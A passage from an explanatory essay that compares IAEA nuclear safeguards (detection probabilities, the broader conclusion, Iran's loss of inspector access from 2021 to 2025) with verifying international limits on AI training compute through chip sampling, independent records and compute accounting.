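The weak point of this method is the probability of detecting a secret facility. Listner and colleagues acknowledge that people in the field had considered it impossible to estimate. A secret plant could be anywhere in the country, signs of an undeclared import could appear anywhere in the world, and nobody knows in advance which sign will matter, so inspectors can't draw a sample from a list as they could with 300 cans.

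They still want a detection probability for the search for undeclared facilities, because the Agency has to divide its budget between that search and declared facilities. The division is hard to justify if only one side has a detection probability. They suggest four ways to obtain the missing one.

| Approach | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy | Assume 10% non-detection if all measures are in place, as at declared facilities | Almost impossible to validate |
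| Bayesian | Combine the signs each activity would leave with a prior probability that it is happening | Nobody knows the prior, and using the same one for every state is unrealistic |
| Frequentist | Count past violations that the Agency detected or missed | Very few known cases |
| Process | Estimate the errors at each stage of information analysis | Each stage still needs a number |

The count of past cases also omits violations that nobody ever discovered, so the estimated non-detection probability is likely to be too low, even with more data.

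The process approach divides the work into planning, collecting, processing, analysing and disseminating information, and explicitly assumes that these stages fail independently. An error at any stage is enough to lose the evidence. If each stage fails 5% of the time, the whole process fails 22.6% of the time when the failures are independent, but only 5% of the time when they all coincide. Dependence between the stages of one layer can therefore reduce misses, even though dependence between whole layers increases them. An analyst who added a beta factor to both would make one of the corrections in the wrong direction.

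The criticism that such numbers can't be known seems right if they are meant as measured detection rates. It is less convincing against stating a range for planning, since the Agency has to divide its budget with or without one.

### What the Agency concludes about a state

The IAEA's published definitions describe a qualitative conclusion about each state, with probabilities used in the work that leads to it. A performance target can specify how likely the IAEA must be to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a certain period. That target applies to one technical objective and helps the IAEA decide how often to inspect and how many items to measure. The IAEA glossary does not describe multiplying the results into one detection probability for the whole state.

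Instead, an evaluation group checks whether all the relevant information about a state is consistent, and internal committees review its findings. If the state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, the Agency can then reach what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities. To reach it, the Agency must have found no indication of diversion, of undeclared production at declared sites, or of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. The Agency judges whether an indication is serious enough to cause concern.

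The IAEA reached the first broader conclusion in 1999. Member states later asked for more explanation of how it tailors safeguards to individual states, which led to its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). The IAEA has followed the approach described in that document and a 2013 report in all the state-level plans it has developed since 2014.

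A qualitative conclusion avoids the false precision of a figure such as 99.9%, but it can still rest on sources that are not independent. When analysts check for consistency, agreement among the accounts, camera recordings and satellite images is strong evidence only if a state could not easily have arranged all three. The published definitions do not provide a way to discount sources that share a cause, so analysts have to judge how much to discount them.

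The broader conclusion can also create dependence between measures. Once the Agency is satisfied that a state has no undeclared activities, it may reduce some checks at declared facilities. Under its older criteria, from 1988 to 1995, it assumed that any state might already be able to turn diverted material into a weapon, and set inspection intensity accordingly. The newer approach saves effort by trusting one set of measures enough to relax another. If the Agency has missed a secret conversion plant, its checks on the material that would feed the plant may be weaker because of that mistake.

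### Iran and the loss of access

Inspections, cameras and electronic monitors can all depend on a state's continued permission. Iran withdrew part of that permission on 23 February 2021, when it stopped applying its additional protocol and the extra monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA lost the protocol's wider access and the data from its enrichment monitors and electronic seals. Some cameras kept recording under a temporary arrangement, but Iran held the recordings. Ordinary inspections under the safeguards agreement continued, so several measures failed together, but not all of them.

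In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and other equipment that the Agency had installed for the nuclear deal. The Agency later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, certain centrifuge parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate.

A larger loss followed in June 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites. The Agency withdrew its inspectors, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The Agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the attacks began, or about ten significant quantities. In November 2025 it reported that it had been unable to verify this stock for five months. The Agency estimates in its glossary that turning pure compounds of highly enriched uranium into metal weapon components takes one to three weeks.

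In the terms of reactor analysis, the root causes were a political decision in 2021 and a war followed by a new law in 2025. The coupling factor both times was the measures' need for access to Iranian sites. A camera and a seal can fully satisfy the 2001 rule for dual systems and still both become useless as soon as the host stops cooperating. The rule addresses tampering and device failure along a diversion path, whereas a withdrawal of access affects every path at once.

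A loss of access, like any cause that disables a whole group of measures, limits what extra devices can achieve. If there is a 5% chance that the state ends access during the year, inspections, cameras and seals together have at least about a 5% chance of missing a diversion, however good each one is.

Unlike a hidden firmware flaw, however, the loss of access is obvious. The IAEA lists the denial or restriction of access as a possible anomaly, so the verifier gets an alarm even though it loses its measurements. The alarm shows that something is wrong with verification, but not whether anyone has moved the uranium. Iran's case also shows that a loss of access isn't always proof of cheating, since inspectors may have to leave because of a war that the host did not start.

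Satellite images and intelligence from other states do not need the host's permission, so they can continue after inspectors leave, but they are much worse at measuring how many kilograms of material are in a container. Sending data abroad as soon as the equipment records it would also help, since a state that later withdraws access could not take back what the Agency already had. The data would not show what happened after the connection ended.

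### Which practices would work for AI

The rule for dual systems applies to AI verification almost unchanged. Under a treaty, two layers could count as separate only if they have no tampering method or failure mode in common. The tap and the power sensors would not qualify, because they run the same firmware. For AI, the rule should also cover the prover's declarations and the analysis cluster.

A treaty would also need to plan for a government withdrawing access. On-chip records, taps, sensors and interviews with employees can all stop if a government closes its data centres to the verifier. A whistleblower who has left the country and a foreign intelligence service do not need the government's permission. Sending signed records to a store outside the country every day would limit how many records the verifier could lose.

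Sampling works for chips because they are countable. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and a verifier wants a 90% chance of noticing that 1,000 of them are missing or fake. The formula gives a sample of 230. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow 16 chips outside monitored facilities, and for the same chance of noticing that 16 are missing, the verifier has to check 13,404. Both figures assume that inspectors choose the sample and can always recognise a fake.

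Material accounting is harder to copy for AI. Plutonium that leaves one container has to go somewhere, so inspectors can compare what went into a plant with what came out, although measurement errors at a large plant can hide a diversion. Computing power is not conserved in this way, because unused chip time leaves nothing to measure. A verifier could multiply the number of chips by their speed and the time available, then subtract the declared work. But if 100,000 chips each averaged 4 × 10^14 operations a second, they would perform about 10^26 operations in a month. A 1% error in the monthly account could hide a training run at the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 operations.

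Nuclear inspectors can often settle a doubt about a broken seal by measuring the material again. After a gap in AI monitoring, a verifier can count the chips again but not the operations they performed during the gap. It could re-run work from saved records, provided the prover had committed to those records before the gap and had not left anything out. Even if every chip is still in its rack when the inspectors return, the prover may have trained a forbidden model and copied it elsewhere. The case for keeping independent records during the gap is therefore stronger for AI than for plutonium.
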